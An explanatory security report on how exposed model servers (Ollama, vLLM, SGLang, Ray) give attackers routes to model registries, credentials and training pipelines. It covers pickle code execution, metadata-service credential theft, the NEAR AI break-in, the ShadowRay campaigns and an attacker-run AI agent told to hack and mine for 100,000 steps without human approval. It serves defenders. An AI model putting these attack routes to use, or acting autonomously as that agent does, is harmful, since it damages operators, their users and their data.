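# How misconfigured model-serving services expose model registries and training pipelines, and how to prevent, detect and respond to it

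## How a model server is connected to the registry and the training pipeline

A company that offers an AI model to users usually runs three systems. The training pipeline is a series of jobs that prepare data, train or tune the model, and save the result. The model registry catalogues and stores model versions. The model server, a program such as vLLM, SGLang, Ollama or Ray Serve, loads one of those versions and answers requests. The pipeline has to deliver models to the registry and the server has to fetch them from it, so network routes and machine accounts connect the three systems.

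If an operator leaves a model server open to outsiders, or gives its service account more permissions than it needs, an attacker who reaches the server may also be able to reach the stored models, the training data or the jobs that build the next version. Security staff call this lateral movement, which means using the network access or credentials of the first compromised system to get into others.

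### From the training job to the user

The chain mainly carries model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Customers who tune a large model on their own data often add only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server applies on top of the original.

A training job runs under a service identity, a machine account with its own permissions (Google Cloud calls it a service account). The job reads a data set from storage and writes weights back to storage, and the registry then records the new version. In Google Cloud's registry, an engineer can track versions and assign one directly to an inference endpoint, the network address where the server takes requests. At deployment, a service identity copies the files from storage and loads them into the server. On Google's Vertex AI, this identity is an account that Google manages,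 as *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains. Many deployments also use a container registry, a store of packaged software images, and an image often includes the model it serves.

| Stage | What it holds | Rights that the work requires | Who should be able to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Training data, job definitions, unfinished weights | Read the data set, write new versions to the registry | Engineers who train models, and the job scheduler |
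| Model registry | Finished weights, adapters, version records | Write for the pipeline, read for the server | The pipeline, the server, and staff who approve releases |
| Container registry | Software images, often with a model inside | Write for the build system, read for the server's host | The build system and the host |
| Model server, management side | The loaded model and its settings | Read the version it serves | Operators and the deployment system |
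| Model server, prediction side | Users' requests and the answers | None beyond the above | Users and their applications |

The third column is accurate only if each stage has its own service identity. Google Cloud recommends a dedicated account for each application, because applications that share an account come to need different permissions over time, and the account ends up with all of them. A model server that shares an account with the training pipeline can write to the registry, although it only needs to read from it.

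### Prediction and management on one server

The prediction interface returns answers, while the management interface loads, deletes or registers models, or starts jobs. Customers need only the prediction interface, but many servers offer both at the same network address.

vLLM is a case in point. An operator can set an API key, a secret string that callers must attach to their requests. According to vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, this key covers the main prediction calls and leaves others on the same server open, including calls that pause the service or replace the model's weights. An operator who sets the key, tries a prediction without it and sees a refusal could easily conclude that the whole server is closed.

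SGLang has a stricter default: its server refuses management calls, such as replacing weights, unless the operator has set a separate administrator's key, and the ordinary key does not authorize them. A related server, described in SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, accepts management calls without a login until the operator sets a key, a default kept for compatibility with older versions. NVIDIA's Triton server does not load new models while running unless the operator enables this function. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that enabling it can let a caller run code of their choice, and says that only trusted operators should have access to it.

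Reinforcement learning uses calls that replace a model server's weights while it is running. The training program has the server produce answers, scores them, adjusts the weights and sends the new weights to the server, many times over. SGLang provides a set of management calls for this purpose. In such a set-up the model server is part of the training pipeline and has a direct network route to the machines that train the model.

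Open defaults are acceptable only if strangers cannot reach the server. An operator can bind the server to an address that only its own machine can use, to one on the company's private network, or to all of the machine's addresses, including a public one. A private network keeps strangers out even without a login, but the same server at a public address loses that protection unless a firewall or gateway replaces it. NVIDIA describes Triton as a component that sits behind a gateway, which checks callers before their requests reach the server.

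According to vLLM's guide, all traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment is insecure by default. The underlying PyTorch library omits authorisation checks for speed and accepts connections from anywhere. One of its components listens on all of a machine's addresses by default, so an operator can unintentionally open a port to the internet.

Attackers can still exploit the prediction interface when the management interface is closed. TechRepublic reported in *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* that researchers at the security company Wiz found three flaws in Triton that together let an outsider take complete control of the server through crafted prediction requests. The outsider can then run their own programs on the server, which is called remote code execution.

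### How a running server gets its credentials

To read from the registry, the server must prove its service identity. Cloud providers let it do this with temporary credentials, which a running machine obtains from an internal address called the metadata service. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how an application on the machine requests the credentials of the machine's role and receives an access key, a secret key and a session token. AWS replaces these automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Engineers therefore do not have to write a password into the server's code or image, where it might remain for years.

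Every program on the machine can reach the metadata service, though nobody can reach it from the internet. The AWS documentation, which packetmischief.ca quotes in *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023), warns that neither authentication nor cryptography protects the data. Google Cloud likewise warns that, by default, any code on the machine can obtain a token from its metadata service, even a process running under the least privileged user account. The metadata service cannot distinguish the model server from a program that an intruder has started on the same machine.

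Code running on the server therefore has all the permissions of the server's service identity. If that identity can list every model in the registry, an intruder who runs code on the server can too. Google's tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so an intruder can copy one and use it from another machine. Expiry limits this only weakly, because an intruder who is still on the server can request a new token.

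### Why loading a model can mean running a program

An outsider may be able to get code onto a server through a model file, without exploiting a network flaw. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model storage formats into data-based and code-based ones. Data-based formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold values in a fixed layout. Code-based formats hold instructions for rebuilding the model, and the most common is pickle, which is part of Python.

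A pickle file is a sequence of commands for an interpreter inside Python. Most of them build ordinary objects, but some fetch a function from a Python library, and others call it with values from the file. A legitimate model file uses these commands to reconstruct parts of the model. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and Python calls it during loading, before anyone can inspect the result. Python's *pickle* documentation warns users to load only data they trust, and not to load files that someone could have tampered with in transit.

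The pickle format remains in wide use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that were created in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) reported that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. Choosing a data-based format does not remove the risk of running untrusted code, because some models need their own program files to work. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with such custom code across five model-sharing platforms. If a user tells the loading software to trust this code, it runs whatever Python the model's publisher put there.

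Since version 2.6, the machine-learning library PyTorch by default loads pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only a list of approved functions. The developer mikaylagawarecki, announcing this in *BC-Breaking Change*, cited an intern at ByteDance who had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by planting code in model checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a job saves during training. The restriction helps a good deal but is not a complete defence. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a crafted file could corrupt memory in the restricted loader and might run code; PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. Strict checks can also reject harmless models, which gives operators a reason to switch the protection off if it happens often. One restricted loader that Qin and colleagues discuss failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models,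 and the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706.

Code from a model runs with the permissions of the process that loads it. According to NVIDIA, on Triton this code can have access to the server's files, credentials and network, and Triton does not sandbox it. Loading a model from an unverified source therefore carries the same security risk as installing an unknown program on the server.

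### Four routes behind the server

The documented cases from 2023 to 2026 illustrate four routes from a serving system to the models and jobs behind it.

The simplest misconfiguration is an open management interface. Anyone who finds one can use functions meant for operators, such as loading a model or starting a job. If that model or job contains code, the code runs on the server, even though the software may be working as its developers designed it.

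An outsider can also make a server request internal addresses, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. Many servers accept a web address in place of a file, such as a picture to be described, and download the content themselves. If the outsider supplies the address of the metadata service, the request comes from inside the machine and the metadata service answers it. The outsider may then obtain the server's credentials without running any code on it. vLLM's guide recommends a list of permitted domains for this reason.

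What an intruder can then reach depends on the permissions of the server's service identity, which can be broad by default. Google Cloud attaches a default account to new virtual machines unless the operator chooses another. In older organisations, that account may automatically hold the Editor role, which allows it to read and change all resources in the project. Google blocks this automatic grant by default for organisations created after May 3, 2024, but the block does not remove the role from accounts that already have it. Many older model servers may therefore have permissions that nobody deliberately granted.

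Shared platforms have an additional boundary called tenant isolation, which separates each customer, or tenant, from the others. It gives tenants separate accounts, networks and storage, and limits what their code can reach. Isolation is especially hard to maintain on model platforms because customers routinely upload models and training jobs that contain code. If isolation is weak, a customer with an ordinary paid account can reach other customers' models even when no server is open to the internet.

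One of these routes often leads to another. An open management interface may let an intruder run code on the server and then get credentials from the metadata service. If those credentials belong to an identity with broad rights, the intruder can access the whole registry.

### Exposure, compromise and theft

Exposure means that a stranger could get in, compromise means that one did, and theft means that something was copied out. Each needs its own evidence. An internet scan that finds an open server proves only exposure. Proof of compromise, such as a job that no employee started, has to come from the server or its logs. To prove theft, investigators need records of what an intruder read and of egress, the traffic that left the system. If the operator kept no such records, finding no evidence of theft is a very weak reason to think nothing was stolen.

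The distinction matters because an operator can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen credential. The provider's filters, usage limits and account bans work only on its own servers, so a thief can run the copy without them and train it further to weaken any refusals the developer built in. If the base model is already public, the loss is the customer's additions. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a stolen adapter lets the thief reproduce a customer's tuning and may reveal sensitive information from the data used to train it.

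An intruder with read-only access to a registry can see its confidential contents but can't alter the models that users receive. Write access can do harm even if every model in the registry is public. An intruder who replaces a stored version can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it, and the replacement reaches them through the normal deployment process under the model's usual name. If the file format allows code, the replacement can also run code on each server that loads it, with that server's credentials. Hadad demonstrated this on Vertex AI, where a model file swapped during upload ran the researcher's code once the victim deployed it.

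Anyone who can write to a registry may therefore be able to control the servers that load models from it, even if those servers accept no connections from outside. Under Google Cloud's rule for code from remote storage, which also applies here, the storage must be at least as well protected as the service identity of the machine that runs the code. An intruder who compromises a server whose identity can write to the registry has a way to reach every other server that loads models from that registry.

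## Inference servers open to the internet: the 2026 scans and the NEAR AI break-in

Many organisations run open models on their own servers instead of paying a provider for each request. Scans in 2026 found thousands of these servers accepting requests from anyone on the internet. NEAR AI is a company that hosts open models and promises to keep users' requests private. In November 2026 an attacker got into one of its model servers and from there reached other company systems.

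### How a private server becomes public

Ollama, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware, by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, as Cornelißen explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). Its interface has no login, so only this restriction keeps strangers out. An operator who wants to use the model from a second computer can change one setting, which makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. On a rented cloud machine with a public address, the provider's firewall is then the last barrier, and a rule that allows traffic from anywhere removes it.

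Docker, a program that runs software in packaged containers, can expose the server without the operator deciding to do so. Ollama's own Docker example publishes the server's port, and by default Docker makes published ports reachable from other machines. Blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not work because Docker routes the traffic past ufw. The operator has to bind the port to the local address explicitly. Even then, in versions before Docker 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment could reach it. Ollama's instructions for remote access show how to forward requests through a web proxy or a tunnel, but leave it to the operator to add a login.

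vLLM's API key protects only some of its endpoints, so a public vLLM server stays partly open unless a firewall or gateway blocks the rest.

Most of the open servers seem to be rented machines. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists 1,686 at Amazon's cloud service and 1,004 at the German host Hetzner. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, found the same concentration and noted that many hosting companies publish tutorials for starting a model server on their machines. Security staff may never hear of such a server. Censys also blames AI coding assistants. According to Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, a developer can use them to set up software in an afternoon, often with permissive settings.

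### What a stranger can do to the stored models

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can list, run and copy its models, load others and create new ones. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, adds that a stranger can delete models or fill the disk with unwanted ones. Copying only duplicates a model under another name on the same server, so a thief would still have to get the files off the machine.

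An Ollama server's local store is in effect a small model registry, and anyone who can reach the server can write to it. A stranger can replace a model by deleting it and creating another under the same name, and the operator would find out only by checking. The new model may use the same weights with a different system prompt (its standing instructions), which changes the answers that every connected application receives.

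Strangers do use these functions. On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, as Cornelißen reports. Entries on 3,091 servers had names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address. Rapid7 also found models from bare IP addresses on 1,817 servers and models from free tunnels or throwaway registries on 1,721. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can open outgoing connections. Some markers from June were still there in November. The true share may be higher, because intruders can delete the entries.

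The entries on 55 servers contained encoded paths to local password files, environment variables, Amazon cloud configuration and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The method resembles an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 does not know which versions the servers were running. Its scan is good evidence that strangers gave commands to these servers and shows what they wanted, but it is not evidence that they took anything.

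### What the scans counted

The largest count comes from Censys, which scans the whole public IPv4 address space. It found AI-related software at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a 63% rise (Pogorelec, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, 2026).

Model servers are only part of this total, which covers 44 products. The most common product, at 113,926 addresses, is n8n, a workflow automation tool that connects AI models with other services. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys also found more than 54,000 control panels of OpenClaw, an AI agent that users host themselves. OpenClaw's developers released the first version with such a panel in January 2026. About half of the rise since October 2025 may therefore come from panels that had not been released when the period began, so the 63% figure is a poor guide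 to how fast open model servers are spreading.

In July, Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) had reported a rise from about 183,000 addresses to 294,000, for 43 tools. The final figures are about a tenth lower, though the growth rate hardly changed. Censys presents them as counts of exposure, not compromise.

Paganini reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) that Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, which checks credentials before letting a web request through. The other 98% were not necessarily usable by strangers, because a server without such a gate may still require a key inside the application or have no model to offer.

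Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes a more direct test by the security company Intruder. Its researchers searched the public logs of web certificates for host names that suggested AI software, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". They sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 1,652 of them (31%) answered, which showed that strangers could use their models. The sample leaves out servers whose names do not suggest AI software, and Marr calls it a slice of what exists.

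The same scan found that only 24 of more than 12,000 installations of Open WebUI, a chat interface for models, had no login. That is 0.2%, compared with 31% for Ollama. The gap suggests that a product's defaults matter a great deal, since Ollama's users probably aren't that much more careless.

Marr also sees an upward trend, because the network company Cisco had found only 18% of servers open in this way in September 2025. The comparison is weak because a difference in method could account for the whole increase. Intruder sent its greeting only to servers that listed a model, whereas TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reported that around 80% of the 1,100 servers in Cisco's sample were running no model.

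Counts of Ollama servers alone differ by a factor of more than thirty. Much of the difference comes from the period each count covers. Censys counted servers on a single day in September 2025. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* also used Censys scans, but counted every separate host that appeared during the study. Many of those hosts were online only briefly, and a smaller, stable group accounted for most of the activity.

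| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | All hosts seen during the study | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | Results from the search engine Shodan, April 2026 | about 25,000 |
| Censys | Hosts seen on one day, September 2025 | about 21,100 |
| LeakIX | Servers visible in February 2026 | about 12,000 |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | Open servers, November 10, 2026 | 7,675 |
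| Marr | Servers found through certificate logs | over 5,200, of which 1,652 answered |

These figures do not form a series, and the fall from 21,100 to 7,675 is no sign that operators have been closing their servers.

Security companies produced most of the counts and have an interest in reporting large numbers. Censys sells tools for managing exposure, and Marr's article ends by announcing that Intruder's platform will find the problems it describes. The word "exposed" therefore needs care, as it can mean anything from a visible login page to a model that anyone can query. Still, there is no good reason to think the vendors made the problem up, since Censys lowered its own figures and insecurestack's independent count is higher than the snapshots by Censys, LeakIX and Rapid7.

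### Whether an open server holds anything worth stealing

The model weights on many of these servers are probably not worth stealing, because anyone can get the same free models more easily from their publishers.

LeakIX found proprietary fine-tuned models on some of the open servers and says they represent months of training work. Some servers held more than 30 models. It is unclear how common private models are. Rapid7 only read model lists and Intruder only sent a greeting, so neither scan tested whether a stranger could download the weights.

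Stored keys are often worth more than the weights. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to several model providers and holds a key for each. Researchers at Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). This exposed the providers' keys, and in tests the researchers could also obtain cloud permissions, which may extend to a model registry even if the gateway stores no model. n8n likewise keeps the credentials for every service its workflows connect to. Of the n8n servers that reveal their version, 76% were running a release with at least one critical flaw, though some of these flaws can be exploited only with particular settings.

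An open server can also let strangers use a paid account. Intruder found 518 models that were connections to commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger may be able to use that account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it cannot tell how many servers were signed in.

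Attackers may also be able to reach company documents. Rapid7 found embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching, on 28% of the servers, and suspects that many of these models are used to search internal documents.

The computing power of these servers is also valuable, and attackers have built tools to take it. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI agent that looks for open models and uses them to plan break-ins (Markovic, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, 2026). Symantec used a decoy server to capture the agent's instructions to the model, which were to scan for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The request included about 74 tool definitions, some of them for controlling a network of infected machines. The decoy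 carried out none of this, so Symantec has evidence of what the operators intended but not of how often they succeeded.

Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The server's owner pays for the processing, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid a commercial provider's bans for abuse. Most AI tools share the same style of interface, so one scanner can find model servers, gateways and forgotten test systems. Similar cases preceded Symantec's discovery. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers between March and May 2026 to run offensive tools, two of them autonomous programs for penetration testing. Before that, Operation Bizarre Bazaar had made tens of thousands of attacks, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

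Owners have little time to correct a mistake. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026), Lenhard found that decoy servers put online in late October 2026 received their first malicious request within five hours. If a model's weights are free to download, an owner whose server is exposed has not lost the model, but can still lose keys, accounts, documents and computing power, and a stranger can change what the model tells its users.

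### The NEAR AI break-in

NEAR AI runs open models on hardware that is supposed to hide users' requests even from the company. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, an attacker exploited a flaw in the model server SGLang that let them remotely run code on one inference server and, from there, get access to the company's infrastructure.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reconstructs the break-in from NEAR AI's public code. SGLang's management call for updating weights can execute code contained in the data it receives, much as loading a pickle file can. NEAR AI's own proxy in front of the server should have blocked outside requests to this call, but a flaw in the proxy let one through. Miller places the attack between November 6 and 8.

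NEAR AI presents the cause as a software flaw, which is broadly right. Its server was not simply open to the internet like the ones in the scans, and the attacker needed flaws in two programs. NEAR AI's configuration also played a part. Miller found that its configuration files never set SGLang's administrator password, which would presumably have made SGLang refuse the request that got through the proxy.

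This account seems inconsistent with SGLang's documented default, which is to refuse such calls without an administrator's key. NEAR AI may have been running a release with a looser default. By November 10, it had not named the affected versions or given the flaw's public catalogue number, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026). Other SGLang operators therefore could not tell from NEAR AI's statements whether their own servers were at risk.

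The attacker went from the inference server to an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already begun to retire. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, and plan and balance information for some of them. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the protected hardware. Logs exposed the API keys of two cloud customers. NEAR AI found no indication that the attacker had read stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

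One system belonged to a product that was being phased out, and the other was left over from an earlier deployment. Going by NEAR AI's description, neither needed to be reachable from an inference server.

NEAR AI says that when it detected the intrusion, it revoked all active sessions and administrative credentials, replaced the tokens of all agents, took Private Chat offline, and installed a fix for SGLang on every inference server. It then replaced all remaining credentials and completed a forensic review. It also revoked the two customers' keys, reported the flaw to the SGLang project, and notified the users whose account details or agents the attacker had accessed. Replacing the remaining credentials after the fix was sensible, because if NEAR AI had replaced them earlier, an intruder still on a server could have collected the new ones too.

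The notifications may have missed some people. The attacker could have watched requests on the affected server on November 8, including those in confidential mode, and NEAR AI had not said whether it contacted the people who sent them. The browser maker Brave runs some chats with its assistant Leo on protected hardware that NEAR AI operates, and NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats.

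NEAR AI does not mention theft of weights, a model registry or a training pipeline in its report. Because the company mainly serves open models, a thief would have gained little from copying the weights. Tampering would be more serious, since the attacker got in through a call meant for replacing weights, and NEAR AI does not say whether it checked the loaded model for changes. The incident is strong evidence that an intruder can move from a model server to other systems, but not that this intruder reached stored models.

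### Confidential computing and its limits

NEAR AI's protection relies on confidential computing, in which special hardware creates a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The user's prompt arrives there encrypted. A proxy inside decrypts it and passes it to the model server, which needs readable text to produce an answer. Neither the company that runs the service nor the owner of the machine can see inside this area.

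SGLang ran inside the confidential computing environment, where prompts were decrypted. Once the attacker could run code within the inference server, encryption no longer protected those prompts. NEAR AI concedes that confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the software inside the environment.

The hardware also signs an attestation, a certificate that identifies the running code. A user or auditor can compare it with the fingerprints of the published source code. A match proves that the provider is running the code it published, but not that this code is safe. At NEAR AI, for example, the published configuration was missing the administrator's password.

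Publishing the software images did give outsiders a chance to notice the weaknesses. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed every image that NEAR AI has released since July 2026. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's management calls needed no password, and in September that only the proxy stood between those calls and the internet. They did not notice the flaw in the proxy or that one of the calls could run code. As far as they knew, the missing password was a careless setting behind a working proxy. It was also the easiest of the three weaknesses to fix, and NEAR AI could have fixed it weeks before the attack without knowing about the other two.

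Another provider, Phala, had a breach in the same month for a different reason. The affected server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the protected hardware was not protecting it, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the sealed area. Miller thinks the hardware, properly used, should have stopped this attack. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among model providers, had sent Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens (the units in which models process text) a day, but it sent none after November 11.

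Information that travels outside the encryption is another weak point. Venice, which resells private inference, encrypts each answer with a key that arrives in an unprotected part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites that part every time. An insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers. A security researcher known as KTibow reported the problem in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had not found it.

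## Ray clusters: a job interface without authentication

Ray is designed to run the code that callers send it. The attackers who broke into Ray clusters from 2023 onwards therefore did not need any software flaws, whereas NEAR AI's attacker needed flaws in two programs to run code on one server.

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. The company Anyscale originally developed it, and the PyTorch Foundation now hosts it. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute*, engineers use Ray to process data, train models and serve them on anything from one machine to thousands.

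### Why submitting a job means running a program

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and usually several worker nodes. An engineer submits a program as a job, and Ray distributes the work among the nodes. The jobs interface shares a network address with the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster.

A job can be any program, including system commands, so without authentication, anyone who can reach the interface can run code on the cluster. Ray's *Security* page warns operators of this and says Ray does not distinguish between running a tuning experiment and installing a rootkit (software that hides an intruder).

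According to the same page, Ray does not isolate jobs in one cluster from each other or limit what each developer can do there. Operators who need such separation have to run several clusters. If a company trains and serves models on the same cluster, a stranger who gets in through the jobs interface also has access to the training pipeline.

### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running applications, reported in March 2024 that attackers were using open Ray clusters in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The oldest trace it found was a job from September 5, 2023 that gave an outsider remote control of a machine. Researchers first published the missing login as a security flaw in November 2023.

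Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, many of them with these assets within an intruder's reach:

- AI models in use, and in some cases users' requests to them
- passwords for production databases
- private keys for logging in to other machines
- access to cloud accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Lambda Labs
- tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and Hugging Face

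Training clusters also usually have access to data sets on disk or in cloud storage. Many of the clusters ran with root privileges, which give full control of a machine. At least one had administrator rights over Kubernetes, which manages a company's software containers.

The Hugging Face tokens matter most for model registries because they let their holder add models to a company's account and overwrite existing ones. An intruder could therefore have used a training cluster to change what other people download. Oligo Security did not report that anyone had done this.

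The evidence of theft is much narrower. Job histories showed that attackers had read the file of password hashes (scrambled versions of users' passwords) several times. They also took computing power, mainly to mine cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs). MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, lists both but no theft of models or data sets. The entry relies on a single source and closely follows Oligo's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

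Oligo Security valued all the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars. The figure is not an estimate of what the victims lost.

### The campaign of 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which a different group, calling itself IronErn440, used the same open interface. Oligo's researchers noticed the campaign in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

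The attackers first sent Ray servers a small job that only contacted an address they were watching. If a server made contact, it had run the job, so the attackers knew it accepted jobs without authentication. They then sent programs that counted the processors and searched for cloud credentials. When a program failed, its error message appeared in the cluster's job history, where the attackers could read it and correct the program.

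The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to take over the rest of a cluster. Ray lets a developer choose which machine runs a task, so the attackers had it list every working machine and started their program on each. This lateral movement required no further flaw or password. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent at on-demand prices. The attackers also used compromised clusters to look for other open ones, which let the campaign spread without a central scanner.

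The attackers again used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency. They also ran a tool that overloads websites with connections, and kept remote sessions open, one for 22 hours. Several groups had evidently found the same clusters, because the attackers' scripts shut down rival miners and blocked the services those miners reported to.

The attackers hid their miners in several ways. One program used only 60% of a cluster's processors, and others had names similar to those of Linux components or a network service. The mining traffic was encrypted and used the same port as ordinary secure web traffic. On some machines, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use of 0% while a miner was running on the GPU. These methods didn't always hide the load, since Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw clusters with processors at 99% or 100%.

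Taking down the attackers' files did little to stop them. Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a GitLab repository. GitLab removed the repository on November 5, and the attackers had a replacement on GitHub by November 10. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, and they opened another within two hours.

The attackers copied credentials that gave full control over a production database. They could also reach companies' own models. One server was connected to shared storage with a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and data sets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say attackers could have stolen such models, but give no evidence that they did. There is good evidence that both campaigns compromised systems that held models, but the theft of weights is only a possibility.

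### Whether a reachable server is an exploitable one

Lumelsky and Elbaz say that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, and some of the servers were decoys run by security researchers. The growth rate is also unclear, because the increase is described as tenfold in a caption in the same article, but growth from a few thousand to 230,000 would be considerably more.

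The earlier count is uncertain too. Two days after Oligo's first report described thousands of compromised servers, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported only 315 hosts worldwide with an exposed Ray dashboard. Part of the gap may be because Oligo counted every machine in a cluster instead of only the one with the dashboard, but neither company published enough detail to confirm this.

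An attacker can exploit an open Ray server without a software flaw, so its version hardly matters if nothing checks the caller. With most other software, a reachable server is exploitable only if it runs a version with a known flaw. Ray had no login of its own when Oligo counted the servers in November 2025, so any protection had to come from something in front of it, such as a proxy that asks for a password.

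The 230,000 figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, and the number of usable clusters could be much lower. Running the attackers' test job would give a better count, but researchers shouldn't run programs on other people's machines without permission.

Owners can test their clusters with a tool that Anyscale released after the first campaign. It uses an outside server to try the ports that Ray uses. A warning means that something responded, but it may not be Ray and may require a login. An all-clear does not prove that the cluster is safe, because a firewall may forward a different outside port to it.

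### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In November 2023, Sierra Haex and researchers at Bishop Fox and Protect AI disclosed five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, the missing login on the jobs interface, is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

In Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Ray's maintainers argued that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, they reasoned, so anyone who can send a request to the dashboard is already entitled to run code and gains no additional power from the missing login. They concluded that the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster and that the operator has to keep untrusted machines away from it.

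They also objected on practical grounds that a built-in login might offer only a "facade of security", and that users who relied on it might neglect network security. They acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of protection.

Oligo Security argued that many operators never learned of this assumption. The industry experts its researchers spoke to did not know that the dashboard included a jobs interface. Official instructions for running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on all network addresses, which contradicted the advice to isolate it. The people who set up Ray often specialize in AI, not security.

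CVE marked the entry as disputed, and many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a scanner could report no problem on a cluster that any stranger could control. The catalogues still disagree about which versions are affected. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, while GitLab lists every version up to 2.49.2 and says there is no solution. A tool that relies on OSV's list could miss most of the releases that behave the same way.

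Anyscale is right that a login would not make Ray safe on an untrusted network. But it assumes that everyone who can reach the dashboard is an authorised user, which was false on the compromised clusters. Anyscale's own hosted clusters already required a login, and the company offered no evidence that requiring one would make users careless about the network. The 2025 campaign came two years after Anyscale had explained the risk publicly, so documentation alone clearly did not protect enough operators.

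A later flaw let attackers reach Ray from inside a trusted network. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes how a malicious website or advertisement could use a developer's browser to run code on a copy of Ray on the developer's machine. Because the request came from inside the network, a firewall against outside connections would not have stopped it. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it in August 2026 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

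### Authentication in current releases

Ray first offered authentication in version 2.52.0, two years after the maintainers promised it. Anyscale's announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), called authentication a missing layer in Ray's security. When authentication is enabled, all machines and users of a cluster share one token, and Ray rejects requests without it. The feature was not on from the start, although the announcement's term "opt-out" suggests that it was. Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default.

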